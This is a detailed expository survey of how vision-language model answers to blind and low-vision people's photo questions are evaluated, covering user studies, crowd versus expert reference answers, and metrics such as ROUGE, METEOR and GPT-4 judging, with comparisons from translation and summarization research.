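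Answers that are nearly right may be the most dangerous. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 BLV people who use AI to identify products. (This is a different Garg from the lead author of ImageInWords.) One respondent's tool identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. Someone who expects canned fruit and hears "canned peaches" has little reason to doubt it, whereas the respondent whose tool identified boots as a food item could tell at once that it was wrong. More than half the respondents said they rarely or never checked product captions with a sighted person.

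People in these studies wanted to hear about uncertainty. One of Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' participants suggested the wording "I can't be too sure, but based on what I see, this is probably..." Another wanted best-effort estimates with caveats instead of silence. Describers in VizWiz-LF often wrote this way about poor photos. Such caveats can lower their answers' plausibility scores, so researchers shouldn't use plausibility as a substitute for correctness.

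### Which details people want

The same people often complain both that answers are too long and that they leave out information. The median Be My AI conversation in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' diary study contained 160 words from the system and 10 from the user. At the time, users couldn't send a question with their first photo, so they had to listen to a general description before asking anything. Six of the 11 participants considered this a serious limitation. One had photographed a room to find her keys and received "a bunch of information that I did not want". Yet in about 40% of the interactions, participants asked for more detail after the description, such as the color of the pillows on a couch.

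These users needed different details more than they needed fewer details. Garg, Tang and colleagues asked about five kinds of error, and respondents most often encountered captions that were accurate but left out something critical. They rated the frequency of this error at 3.82 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), compared with 2.66 for captions that were completely made up. One person wanted to know the color of a lipstick and heard everything on the package except the color. Another learned that a can held "beans" but not what kind.

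Other recent studies contain similar complaints. All 24 participants in *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?* (2025) wanted to be able to ask questions for at least one of their most important tasks. One said that a device should ideally read "only what I'm interested in". In *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026), a BLV scientist heard that black lines on a map marked subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides under another. This was accurate, but useless to the scientist without knowing where the zones were. Another participant thought a figure had fewer panels than it did because the model had described only some of them.

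People also differ in how much detail they want. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe a potter who questioned the model at length about how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person, and an athlete who preferred applications that needed less prompting. Preferences also change with the purpose. For *It's Kind of Context Dependent*, Jiang, Jung and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 blind people about video descriptions. They wanted to know about actions and equipment in how-to videos, but cared more about people, clothing and settings in short social media videos.

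An, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* that even people judging descriptions for the same purpose, getting around on foot, disagreed widely about whether a description was sufficient and concise. Six blind and low-vision people in South Korea compared descriptions by small open models with versions that GPT-4o mini had revised. They mostly preferred the small models' versions and found the revised ones overly cautious or redundant. They liked descriptions that began with an overview and then gave details, an order the *Description Key* also recommends to professional describers. In a second round, participants considered human-written descriptions more effective than the models', but only four people took part.

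Usefulness, relevance and correctness are different qualities of an answer. Suppose someone asks the color of a green T-shirt. "Green" is correct and relevant, and probably all the person needs. "The T-shirt is green, with a small white logo, and it is lying on a wooden chair" is also correct, but the chair is irrelevant. The logo might help someone who owns two green shirts. "The T-shirt is navy blue with a small white logo" is relevant and sounds at least as convincing, but it is incorrect and could lead the person to wear the wrong shirt.

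A longer answer can be more useful if it adds a detail the person needs but didn't think to ask for. Beyond some point, extra length makes the answer less relevant. It doesn't make the central claim more accurate, and each added statement could be wrong. Length can help with correctness in one way, by leaving room for the writer to say how sure they are.

### Whose preferences a reference should follow

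A reference answer makes one person's choice of details the standard for every model. In VizWiz-LF, that person was a sighted describer who had never met the asker. Professional conventions can only help a describer estimate what a particular reader wants. The askers had sent in their questions years earlier, so nobody could ask them whether they wanted to know about the sun-protection label.

Sighted people's preferences are much easier to collect than BLV people's, which can bias the research. For *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) had both groups read Wikipedia articles and then rate descriptions of the images in them. They recruited 16 BLV people through email lists to rate 68 descriptions, with four ratings for each. They explain that recruiting this way is slow, and that the crowdsourcing platforms where researchers usually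 find large samples are inaccessible to blind workers.

Kapur and Kreiss (2024) used these ratings in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences*. They found that reference-based scores followed sighted people's ratings more closely than those of blind and low-vision people. Description length, the context in which the image appeared and the number of references all seemed to affect the gap. A researcher who checks a metric only against sighted people's ratings may therefore overestimate how well it works for the people the descriptions are meant to serve.

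The evidence is limited to 18 images and 16 BLV readers, and the texts were general descriptions, not answers to questions. Writers can learn something from a question about what the reader wants, so the gap might be smaller for question answering. But Huh and colleagues' BLV and sighted participants also disagreed about relevance, even when they had a question.

If researchers must rely on sighted raters, they should let them see the photo. *ContextRef* (2023), a benchmark for metrics that work without references, cites earlier evidence that sighted people's ratings match those of blind and low-vision (BLV) people slightly better after they have seen the image. Huh and colleagues likewise concluded that sighted people who haven't seen the photo are a poor substitute for BLV raters. Sighted raters also need the image to tell whether a description is true.

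The product study by Garg, Tang and colleagues shows that BLV readers and sighted checkers can also share the work. The researchers first tried to use VizWiz's crowd-written captions as references, but the captions varied in detail and in whether they identified the product correctly, so a low score could come from a bad model or a bad reference. The team also rejected BLEU, BERTScore and similar metrics, because a caption could score well despite a serious error or omission.

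The researchers wrote their own references instead. Because survey respondents had asked for specifics, each reference recorded the product's type, brand and variety, such as a flavor or "low sodium". One researcher filled these in, consulting the crowd's captions and searching online where necessary, and a second checked them. The team dropped any photo whose product they couldn't confirm, leaving 1,859 photos. Four researchers then judged 7,436 model captions. They accepted "soda" for "soft drink" but marked a caption wrong if it called fried chicken grilled. Their agreement on a practice set was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

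Under this standard, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified 98% of the products in clear photos and 75% of those in photos with blur, bad framing or similar problems. The second figure may be too high, because the researchers had removed photos in which they couldn't identify the product themselves.

These references are short, like the crowd's answers, but BLV people helped determine what they should contain. They work well for products, where the same few facts matter to most buyers. They would be harder to write for an open question about a painting or a street. They also don't measure how easy a caption is to use, since a caption that mentions the flavor after 200 words about the package can still count as correct.

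For VizWiz-LF, researchers could ask blind and low-vision readers to mark each sentence in the describers' answers as essential, welcome or unnecessary. Sighted people would check the same sentences against the photos. A model could then lose points for omitting an essential fact or stating a false one, but not for omitting a nonessential detail, such as the white logo on a T-shirt.

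## How the choice of reference changes a model's score

Overlap metrics count every word in the reference equally, whether it is a product's name or "the", so they don't distinguish essential details from optional ones. The same model answer can therefore get a very different score when researchers replace a crowd worker's reference with a describer's.

### Precision, recall and F1

A basic overlap score needs three counts: the words in the candidate answer (*t*), the words in the reference (*r*), and the matches between them (*m*). Each word in the reference can match only one word in the candidate, so a candidate that contains "Blistex" twice gets one match if the reference contains it once.

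Precision is the share of the candidate's words that match, and recall is the share of the reference's words that match:

precision = *m* / *t*

recall = *m* / *r*

Either number is easy to inflate. Against the reference "blistex", a candidate that lists every brand of lip balm has perfect recall. Against a full sentence, the one-word candidate "the" usually has perfect precision. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low:

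F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*m* / (*t* + *r*)

ROUGE is a family of such scores. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Researchers usually report the F1 version. Huh and colleagues don't specify which ROUGE score they used, so the examples below use F1 on single words.

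METEOR differs from ROUGE in what it counts as a match and in how it combines the counts. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, pair each word in the candidate with at most one word in the reference. They look for identical words first, then for shared stems, and finally for synonyms. They also give recall nine times the weight of precision, because recall alone had followed human judgments of translation systems better than precision or BLEU. Their weighted average simplifies to:

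F-mean = 10*m* / (*t* + 9*r*)

An extra word in the candidate and an extra word in the reference lower the F1 score equally, but the extra reference word lowers the METEOR score nine times as much as the extra candidate word.

METEOR then applies a penalty for scattered matches. The program groups the matched words into the fewest possible "chunks", which are runs of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts:

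penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / *m*)³

METEOR = F-mean × (1 − penalty)

In Banerjee and Lavie's example, the candidate is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference is the same sentence with "then" added after "president". All six candidate words match, in two chunks. F1 is 12/13, or 0.92. F-mean is 60/69, or 0.87, and a penalty of about 2% lowers the METEOR score to 0.85.

Under this formula, a single matched word always receives the full 50% penalty, because it is one chunk out of one match. The candidate "blistex" therefore scores only 0.5 against the identical reference "blistex". In *Meteor*, Lavie and Agarwal (2007) later adjusted the constants to fit human ratings more closely. The version they tuned to adequacy and fluency together gives recall a little less weight and cuts the maximum penalty to 28%, so a METEOR score depends partly on which release of the program was used.

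### What happens with a one-word reference

Suppose the reference is one word long and a candidate of *n* words contains it once. Then *m* = 1, *r* = 1 and *t* = *n*, so precision is 1/*n*, recall is 1, and

F1 = (2 × 1) / (*n* + 1) = 2 / (*n* + 1)

If an answer contains the right word, its score depends only on its length. A one-word answer scores 1, a three-word answer 0.5 and a 19-word answer 0.1. "This is a tube of Blistex motor oil" would score the same as Gemini's "This is a tube of Blistex lip balm."

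Against the crowd's answer, "blistex", Gemini's eight-word answer scores 2/9, or 0.22. The describer's 27-word answer scores 2/28, or 0.07, and GPT-4V's 38-word answer scores 2/39, or 0.05. GPT-4V's first sentence identified the item as "a tube of Blistex lip balm", and its second explained what the brand makes and mentioned that the tube seemed to have an SPF. All three answers identify the product, but the shortest scores more than four times as high as the longest.

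With the describer's answer as the reference, the order changes. Gemini's answer shares 5 words with that reference, which gives an F1 of 10/35, or 0.29. GPT-4V's answer shares 11, which gives 22/65, or 0.34.

| Answer | Words | F1, crowd reference | F1, expert reference | METEOR, crowd reference | METEOR, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4V | 38 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
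| Describer | 27 | 0.07 | – | 0.14 | – |

The METEOR figures use the 2005 formula and count only identical words as matches. With the 2007 constants, Gemini falls from 0.31 to 0.17 and GPT-4V rises from 0.09 to 0.29, so the reversal occurs with both versions of the formula.

GPT-4V's new lead has little to do with the quality of its answer. Eight of its 11 matches are "the", "is" and "a" (twice each), "of" and "and". The other three are "tube", "Blistex" and "SPF". Gemini also has "tube" and "Blistex", so "SPF" is the only informative match that GPT-4V has and Gemini lacks. Neither model gets credit for "lip balm", because the describer never mentioned what Blistex is. Someone who didn't know the brand would probably have found those two words the most useful in either answer.

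### The same comparison on 360 answers

Huh and colleagues compared the two kinds of reference on 360 answers written by GPT-4V, Gemini and the describers, with equal numbers from each question type. They scored the models' answers with four metrics, first against the crowd's majority answer and then against the describer's full answer. They could score the describers' answers only against the crowd's majority answer, because each question had a single describer.

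| Metric | GPT-4V, crowd reference | GPT-4V, expert reference | Gemini, crowd reference | Gemini, expert reference | Describers, crowd reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| METEOR | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 judge (LAVE) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Whether GPT-4V or Gemini came out better depended on the reference. The comparison used the November 2023 version of GPT-4V and the first version of Gemini that could process images, so the ranking itself hardly matters now.

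Gemini beat both GPT-4V and the describers on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore when scored against the crowd's answers. A researcher with only those scores would have concluded that Gemini answered blind people's questions better than professional describers did. Against the expert references, Gemini and GPT-4V tied on ROUGE and BERTScore, and GPT-4V led clearly on METEOR.

Huh and colleagues also report unigram (single-word) overlap, which is 0.36 for the describers, 0.35 for GPT-4V and 0.22 for Gemini. They don't define the measure, but it is probably the share of the crowd's words that appear in the answer. If so, the longer answers contained more of the crowd's words than Gemini's did, and they scored lower on ROUGE mainly because of the other words they contained.

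The GPT-4 judge gave GPT-4V a higher average score than Gemini with either reference, but the gap grew from 0.13 to 0.31 because Gemini's average fell by 0.18 while GPT-4V's didn't change. If Huh and colleagues converted the judge's three ratings to 0, 0.5 and 1, as LAVE's designers did, Gemini's drop is equivalent to 36 in every 100 of its answers falling one level, for instance from "correct" to "incomplete".

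In Huh and colleagues' table, five of the eight scores were higher with long references than with short ones, GPT-4V's judge score stayed the same, and Gemini's METEOR and judge scores fell. This contradicts the paper's statement that long references increased the score for all metrics. Averaging the two models doesn't resolve the contradiction, because the average judge score fell from about 0.70 to 0.61. The statement is accurate for ROUGE and BERTScore.

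The table has no margins of error. If each source supplied a third of the 360 answers, each average is based on 120 answers. A difference of 0.02, such as Gemini's fall on METEOR, could easily be chance, but GPT-4V's rise from 0.08 to 0.29 and Gemini's fall on the judge's scale are probably too large to be chance. BERTScore is also hard to interpret because all its values lie between 0.80 and 0.87, so a gap that looks negligible may cover much of the metric's practical range.

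### Why a fuller reference can lower a score

A long reference limits how high a short answer can score. If a 16-word candidate, about Gemini's average, is scored against a 41-word reference, the describers' average, recall is only 39% even when all 16 words match. F1 can't exceed 0.56, and METEOR can't exceed 0.42. A 73-word candidate, GPT-4V's average, could reach 0.72 on F1 and 0.93 on METEOR against the same reference. In the Blistex example, Gemini's METEOR score would have risen only if all eight of its words had matched the describer's answer.

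METEOR also penalizes extra words less than F1 does. Extra words raise F1 only if the share of them that match is more than half the current F1, but they raise METEOR's F-mean if that share is more than a tenth of the current F-mean. GPT-4V's second sentence about the lip balm adds 26 words but only four matches, three of which are "is", "a" and "and". It lowers F1 against the expert reference from 0.36 to 0.34 but raises METEOR from 0.22 to 0.28. Tuning a model to do well on METEOR with long references would probably make it wordy.

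The GPT-4 judge's instructions can also favor answers that cover more of the reference, although the judge doesn't count words. Its middle rating is for incomplete answers. In one of Huh and colleagues' worked examples for the judge, the reference describes two cartoon cats with a pink heart behind them. The candidate answer mentions two animated animals hugging and gets the middle rating because it names neither the species nor the background. A judge that follows this example could accept "This is a tube of Blistex lip balm" when the reference is "blistex" but mark the same answer as incomplete when the reference mentions a sun-protection label.

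Whether that is fair depends on what the model was asked to do. Huh and colleagues asked the describers for detail, but by default they gave the models only the photo and the question, with no indication that the responses would be compared with a 41-word answer. Gemini may have lost some points for real omissions and others for short replies that were reasonable given the prompt.

A score can also fall because the two references disagree. For the photo of bedding, Gemini's "Pale yellow" has an F1 of 0.67 against the crowd's "yellow". Its F1 is only 0.09 against the describer's 21-word answer, which called the bedding soft orange. The only matching word comes from that answer's description of the flowers.

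The crowd and the describers often disagree even about whether a photo contains the answer. The describers answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd had labeled unanswerable. For one of these, most of the visible crowd responses were either "unsuitable" or labels such as "lotion", while the describer reported a pink Avon bottle with some French text on it. The describers also said they couldn't answer 61 of the 370 questions that the crowd had answered. Asked for the brand of some shoes, several workers typed "vans", but the describer replied that the image was blurry and the brand label wasn't showing. A model that answered "vans" would be right according to the crowd but unsupported according to the describer.

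The two groups disagreed about whether 160 of the 600 questions (27%) were answerable. Huh and colleagues report that the groups agreed on 52%, but their counts give 73%. The researchers probably counted only the 309 questions that both groups treated as answerable and left out the 131 that both treated as unanswerable.

These labels affect the scores directly. In a separate test, Huh and colleagues had the GPT-4 judge compare answers from all seven sources with the crowd's. The describers scored 0.60 and GPT-4V scored 0.68. The researchers then told the models to decline any question that couldn't be answered from the photo. LLaVA, an open model, declined 41% of questions, up from 7%, and its score rose from 0.43 to 0.61, slightly above the describers'. Some of that gain was deserved, since declining is the right response when a label in the photo is unreadable. But a model that declined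 all 230 questions would also match the crowd on the 99 that a describer managed to answer.

### Scoring only the sentences that answer the question

Because most datasets have only short references and describers are expensive, Huh and colleagues also tried a cheaper option, which was to keep the crowd's reference and shorten the candidate answer. GPT-4 had already labeled each sentence's functional role, so they extracted the sentences labeled "answer" and scored only those.

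In the Blistex example, this would probably leave the first sentence of each long answer. GPT-4V's 38 words would shrink to 12, and its F1 against "blistex" would rise from 0.05 to 0.15. The describer's 27 words would shrink to 10, and F1 would rise from 0.07 to 0.18. Gemini's single sentence would stay at 0.22. The averages over the 360 answers changed in much the same way:

| Metric, crowd reference | GPT-4V, whole answer | GPT-4V, answer sentences | Gemini, whole answer | Gemini, answer sentences | Describers, whole answer | Describers, answer sentences |
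|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| METEOR | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 judge (LAVE) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Extraction raised GPT-4V's ROUGE score by 0.15, nearly as much as the 0.18 gained by switching to expert references. It raised METEOR by 0.09, less than half the 0.21 gained from expert references. Gemini still led GPT-4V on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, by at most 0.03. The scores given by GPT-4 as judge barely changed, presumably because it can find the answer in a paragraph without extraction.

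Huh and colleagues also combined extraction with the expert references. GPT-4V then outscored Gemini on ROUGE (0.32 vs. 0.26), METEOR (0.31 vs. 0.21) and the judge's score (0.73 vs. 0.51). The paper's column headings suggest that only the candidates were shortened, but the conference poster pairs extracted candidates with extracted references. The poster is probably right. Extraction hardly changes Gemini's answers, yet Gemini's judge score rose from 0.45 to 0.51, which makes sense if the references had become shorter and easier to match. GPT-4V kept its lead, so its advantage with expert references didn't come only from side remarks.

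Extraction can't make up for a bad reference. In the sample record that Huh and colleagues publish with their data, someone asks for the name of an item, and GPT-4V answers that it is called "Chicken Hot Pot". Of the ten crowd workers, three had entered "unsuitable", two "potatoes", two "chicken pot", and the other three a different answer each, so "unsuitable" became the majority answer. Neither GPT-4V's 60-word answer nor the 22-word sentence that extraction keeps contains that word. If "chicken pot" had won, F1 would have been 0.06 for the whole answer and 0.17 for the extracted sentence.

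Extraction removes the sentences in this record that describe the picture on the package, which shows sliced potatoes and pieces of chicken, and that give the weight as 400 grams. These details could help someone decide what to cook. They could also be wrong, but a model would lose no points for inventing them because they aren't scored.

Extraction can also remove caveats. One answer that the researchers labeled as an example for GPT-4 estimates the number of video games on some shelves. Two of its six sentences are labeled "answer". One gives a count for each shelf, and the other gives a total of at least 68. Extraction would drop three sentences warning that the photo is unclear, that the numbers are rough and that more games might be hidden. Those warnings would help a blind reader decide how far to trust the number, but they would have no effect on the score.

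Some answers would disappear entirely because they contain no "answer" sentence. By GPT-4's labels, this is true of about 31% of GPT-4V's answers to the 600 questions and 17% of the describers', usually because the writer said the photo didn't show what the person wanted to know. Huh and colleagues don't explain how they scored an empty extract. Keeping the sentences labeled "answer failure" would let a judge compare them with a crowd label such as "unanswerable". An overlap metric would still give no credit to a reply like "The expiration date on the cheese is not visible in the image", because it shares no words with that label.

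Extraction needs no new human writing, but someone has to run the labeling program on every new model's answers, and the program's mistakes affect the score. Extraction tests whether the model's central answer agrees with the crowd's. Comparing the answer with a full expert reference also tests how many of the describer's additional details the model included.

Huh and colleagues suggest checking the other roles separately instead of discarding them. A program could check sentences that confirm what the photo shows against the image, and fact-check sentences that draw on outside knowledge. For the hot pot, it would compare the 400 grams with the label in the photo. Neither "unsuitable" nor "chicken pot" could have shown whether the weight was right.

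## Whether expert references make automatic scores more accurate

When Huh and colleagues replaced crowd-written reference answers with ones by expert describers, GPT-4V's average ROUGE score rose from 0.04 to 0.22. GPT-4V's answers were the same both times, so the rise alone doesn't show that the new scores measure their quality more accurately. Scores are more accurate if they match people's ratings of the answers more closely.

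Suppose people rate three answers 1, 2 and 3 for correctness, and a metric scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If a new reference raises the scores to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the metric separates good answers from bad ones only as well as before. If the new scores were 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the average would be just as high, but the metric would rank the best answer below the second best.

### Pearson and Kendall correlation

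Researchers usually measure this agreement with one of two statistics, both of which run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation shows how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If each answer has a human rating *x* and a metric score *y*, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

An answer raises *r* when its rating and score are both above average or both below, and lowers *r* when one is above and the other below. In the example, *r* is 1 for the original scores, still 1 after the uniform rise, and 0.5 after the swap. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line prediction from the scores accounts for.

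Kendall correlation uses only the order. It takes every pair of answers and checks whether the metric and the people put the same one ahead:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

After the swap, two of the three pairs are in the right order, so *τ* is 1/3. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + *τ*)/2.

The correlation between automatic and human scores also depends on whether researchers compare single answers or whole systems. At the segment level, they correlate the scores of single answers or sentences. At the system level, they average each system's scores over a whole test and check whether the averages put the systems in the right order. System-level correlations are usually much higher because many errors on single sentences cancel out in the average. The same metric can have a correlation of 0.15 on sentences and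 0.8 on systems.

### Describers' answers as references

Huh and colleagues calculated segment-level Pearson correlations between four metrics and the correctness ratings of sighted people who had the photos.

| Metric | Crowd reference, whole answer | Crowd reference, answer sentences | Expert reference, whole answer | Expert reference, answer sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
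| METEOR | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | −0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 judge (LAVE) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The column order here corrects a slip in the paper. The original table repeats the heading for crowd references with whole answers under both METEOR and BERTScore, so it has more headings than numbers. Matching them from left to right would wrongly assign the judge's 0.46 and 0.43 to the crowd's references. Without the repeats, every metric has the same column order as in the paper's main table of scores. The corrected order also fits the conference poster, where Huh and colleagues write that long references gave a better correlation with human judgment.

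The poster's statement holds for the judge and BERTScore but not for the overlap metrics. With whole answers, ROUGE fell from 0.15 to 0.05 and METEOR from 0.18 to 0.16, probably because many of the matches with a describer's answer are common words such as "the" and "is", which correct and incorrect answers both contain. A judge can ignore those words and use the additional facts.

Describers may also have helped the judge by answering many questions that the crowd had labeled unanswerable. A judge given only that label will probably reject a correct identification. Recalculating the correlations without those questions would show how much of the gain came from them.

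ROUGE and METEOR did best with the crowd's references when they scored only the sentences that answer the question. This raised their correlations to 0.22 and 0.26, respectively. Extracting those sentences made little difference to the judge.

All these correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.46 means that the judge's scores account for about 21% of the variation in correctness ratings, up from 12% at 0.34. Even a very good metric would have a correlation below 1, because raters disagree and the rating scale has only three levels.

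The comparison is also less exact than it appears in the table. The paper lists 360 answers as the basis for all the correlations, but a third of those were the describers' own, which had no expert reference. The expert columns therefore probably cover only the 240 model answers. With 240 answers, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so the drop in ROUGE's correlation could be due to chance. The judge's gain is better evidence because it is larger and also appears after extraction, but both results come from the same questions and describers.

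### Four grades of translation

Translation offers a cleaner test, because researchers can pay several translators to translate the same sentences with the same basic instruction. Much of the evidence comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose organizers have people rate competing systems.

Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, used English news sentences from WMT 2020 and their Czech translations by competing systems. Each sentence had four human references: two from ordinary translation agencies, one from a higher-quality agency, and one from translation scholars, who aimed for the best possible translation. The scholars' reference was the most expensive.

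Zouhar and Bojar scored the systems' translations against each reference with six metrics. Besides BLEU, they used chrF, which counts shared character sequences, and TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. The other three, BLEURT and two versions of COMET, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. They then calculated segment-level Kendall correlations between the metric scores and human ratings, using only pairs of translations whose human ratings differed by more than 25 points out of 100.

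| Reference | BLEU | chrF | TER | COMET (2020) | COMET (2022) | BLEURT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agency 1 | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.172 | 0.189 | 0.159 | 0.129 |
| Ordinary agency 2 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.092 | 0.176 | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| Higher-quality agency | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.199 | 0.154 |
| Translation scholars | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.105 | 0.181 | 0.192 | 0.178 | 0.147 |

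The higher-quality agency's references gave the best average, 0.154, ahead of the scholars' more expensive ones, but the differences are small. With those references, the metrics put about 57.7% of pairs in the right order. With the worst references, which averaged 0.129, they put about 56.5% in the right order, or roughly one fewer pair in every hundred.

The choice of metric mattered more than the choice of reference. The 2022 version of COMET was far more accurate with the weakest reference than BLEU was with the best one, and its results hardly depended on who had written the reference. A version of the 2020 COMET that uses no reference reached 0.171, which is better than BLEU, chrF or TER with any of the four references and almost the same as the ordinary 2020 COMET with the weakest one.

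According to Zouhar and Bojar, the weakest reference consisted largely of corrected output from one of the competing systems. That system's sentences would then match the reference unusually well whatever their quality, so the translators' skill may not explain the whole gap between the worst and best references.

### Why the best translation was not the best reference

The scholars preserved meaning but often restructured sentences. Czech uses word order to show which information is new, and the scholars wanted to avoid translationese, the unnatural style of a translation that follows its source too closely. The machine translations of 2020 followed their sources closely, so fewer of their words appeared in the same order as in the scholars' versions.

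Zouhar and Bojar illustrate the problem with the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best". One system's Czech translation means roughly "Three Scottish students were ranked among the best in Europe". They scored it against 13 good reference translations. It got 100 BLEU against an identical reference, but 60 against one that left out only the word for "were". Against the reference they considered best, which means something like "Europe's elite now also includes three Scottish students", it got 10. COMET compares meaning, so it should be less affected by differences in wording, but its score also fell, from 131 to 78 on the scale used in the paper.

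The example shows that a single sentence's score can depend heavily on chance. If two systems are equally good but only one happens to choose the reference's sentence structure, that one gets a high score and the other gets a low one.

The study's average scores also show that higher scores are not necessarily more accurate. BLEU averaged 31.5 with the second ordinary agency's references and 27.3 with the scholars', but its correlation with human ratings was 0.103 with both sets.

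Zouhar and Bojar expect the scholars' translations to work better as references once systems write more naturally. Language models have since made machine translation much more fluent, so the ranking of the four references could differ today. The study also covers only one language pair and too few sentences to rank whole systems. Zouhar and Bojar advise avoiding the poorest references without paying for the most refined, and they provide an algorithm for dividing a budget among the grades.

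### Paraphrasing a reference on purpose

In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) made BLEU more accurate by deliberately restructuring the sentences in the references, so restructuring doesn't always make a reference worse.

The researchers used 22 English–German translation systems from WMT 2019 and a test set of 1,997 sentences. A professional translation service wrote a second reference for every sentence. Other linguists at the service then paraphrased both the official WMT reference and the new one. In a trial, the linguists had made only minor changes, so the researchers told them to paraphrase as much as possible, using synonyms and different sentence structures. People also rated each reference for adequacy, or how well it expressed the source sentence.

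| Reference | Adequacy (0–100) | Kendall correlation of BLEU with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Official WMT translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the official translation | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |

These are system-level correlations, so they aren't comparable with Zouhar and Bojar's. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, and the rise from 0.72 to 0.79 means BLEU put about eight more pairs in the right order. Raters gave the paraphrase that produced this improvement a lower adequacy rating than either translation. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters undervalued the paraphrases because a sentence that mirrors its source is easier to check.

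Scores were also much lower with the paraphrases. Facebook's system, which people rated highest, fell from 43.6 BLEU to 15.1. But its rank among the seven best systems rose from sixth with the official reference to first with the paraphrase.

The researchers then checked which four-word sequences in Facebook's translations matched the references. The most frequent matches were phrases such as ", he said." with the standard reference, and phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake" with the paraphrase. Paraphrasing had removed many of the matches that a system could get by translating the source word for word, and most of the remaining matches carried information. ROUGE probably had the opposite problem with the describers' long answers.

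Another test compared a plain system with two that the researchers had trained or corrected in ways that made their German more natural. People rated both above the plain system. BLEU with the official reference put the plain system first, at 39.4 against 37.9 and 34.6. With the paraphrase, the three scores were in the right order, though only 0.4 apart. With the composite of best-rated sentences, the order was still wrong, despite the composite's adequacy of 95.3. Freitag and colleagues point out that researchers may have discarded useful methods because stiff translations scored better against their references.

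The paraphrases also helped most other metrics. METEOR's correlation rose from 0.74 to 0.81 and BERTScore's from 0.78 to 0.82, but TER's didn't improve. On the 2018 WMT test, a paraphrased reference raised BLEU's correlation from 0.75 to 0.91.

These results seem to conflict with Zouhar and Bojar's, where restructuring made the scholars' references less useful. The reason may be that they compared scores for single sentences, while these results compare averages over nearly 2,000 sentences. A heavily restructured reference leaves few matches in each sentence, so a single sentence's score depends heavily on chance. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, and the average is more accurate because there are fewer uninformative matches. Nobody has confirmed this by testing the same references at both levels, and the studies also differ in language and in the systems they scored.

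In Freitag and colleagues' study, the paraphrasers and translators came from the same professional service, so the gain from paraphrasing was due to different instructions rather than greater expertise.

### Replacing poor news summaries

New references can help much more when the old ones weren't written to serve as references. Two standard datasets for news summarization, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, take their reference summaries from text that news websites had already published. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet points that accompany an article. XSUM uses the bold opening of a BBC article and removes it from the article, so the summary can contain facts that the remaining text doesn't.

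In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate these reference summaries and summaries from a range of models. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that the article supports. Coherence and relevance are rated from 1 to 5. The last column shows how closely ROUGE-L's ranking of the systems matched people's ranking on each quality.

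| Dataset and quality | Rating of the references | ROUGE-L's Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| CNN/DailyMail, coherence | 3.20 | 0.48 |
| CNN/DailyMail, relevance | 3.94 | 0.72 |
| XSUM, faithfulness | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| XSUM, coherence | 4.13 | 0.71 |
| XSUM, relevance | 3.00 | 0.30 |

ROUGE-L was most accurate on the qualities that the references had. XSUM's references were coherent but mostly unfaithful, and on that dataset ROUGE-L, METEOR, BERTScore and two other metrics tended to rank less faithful systems higher.

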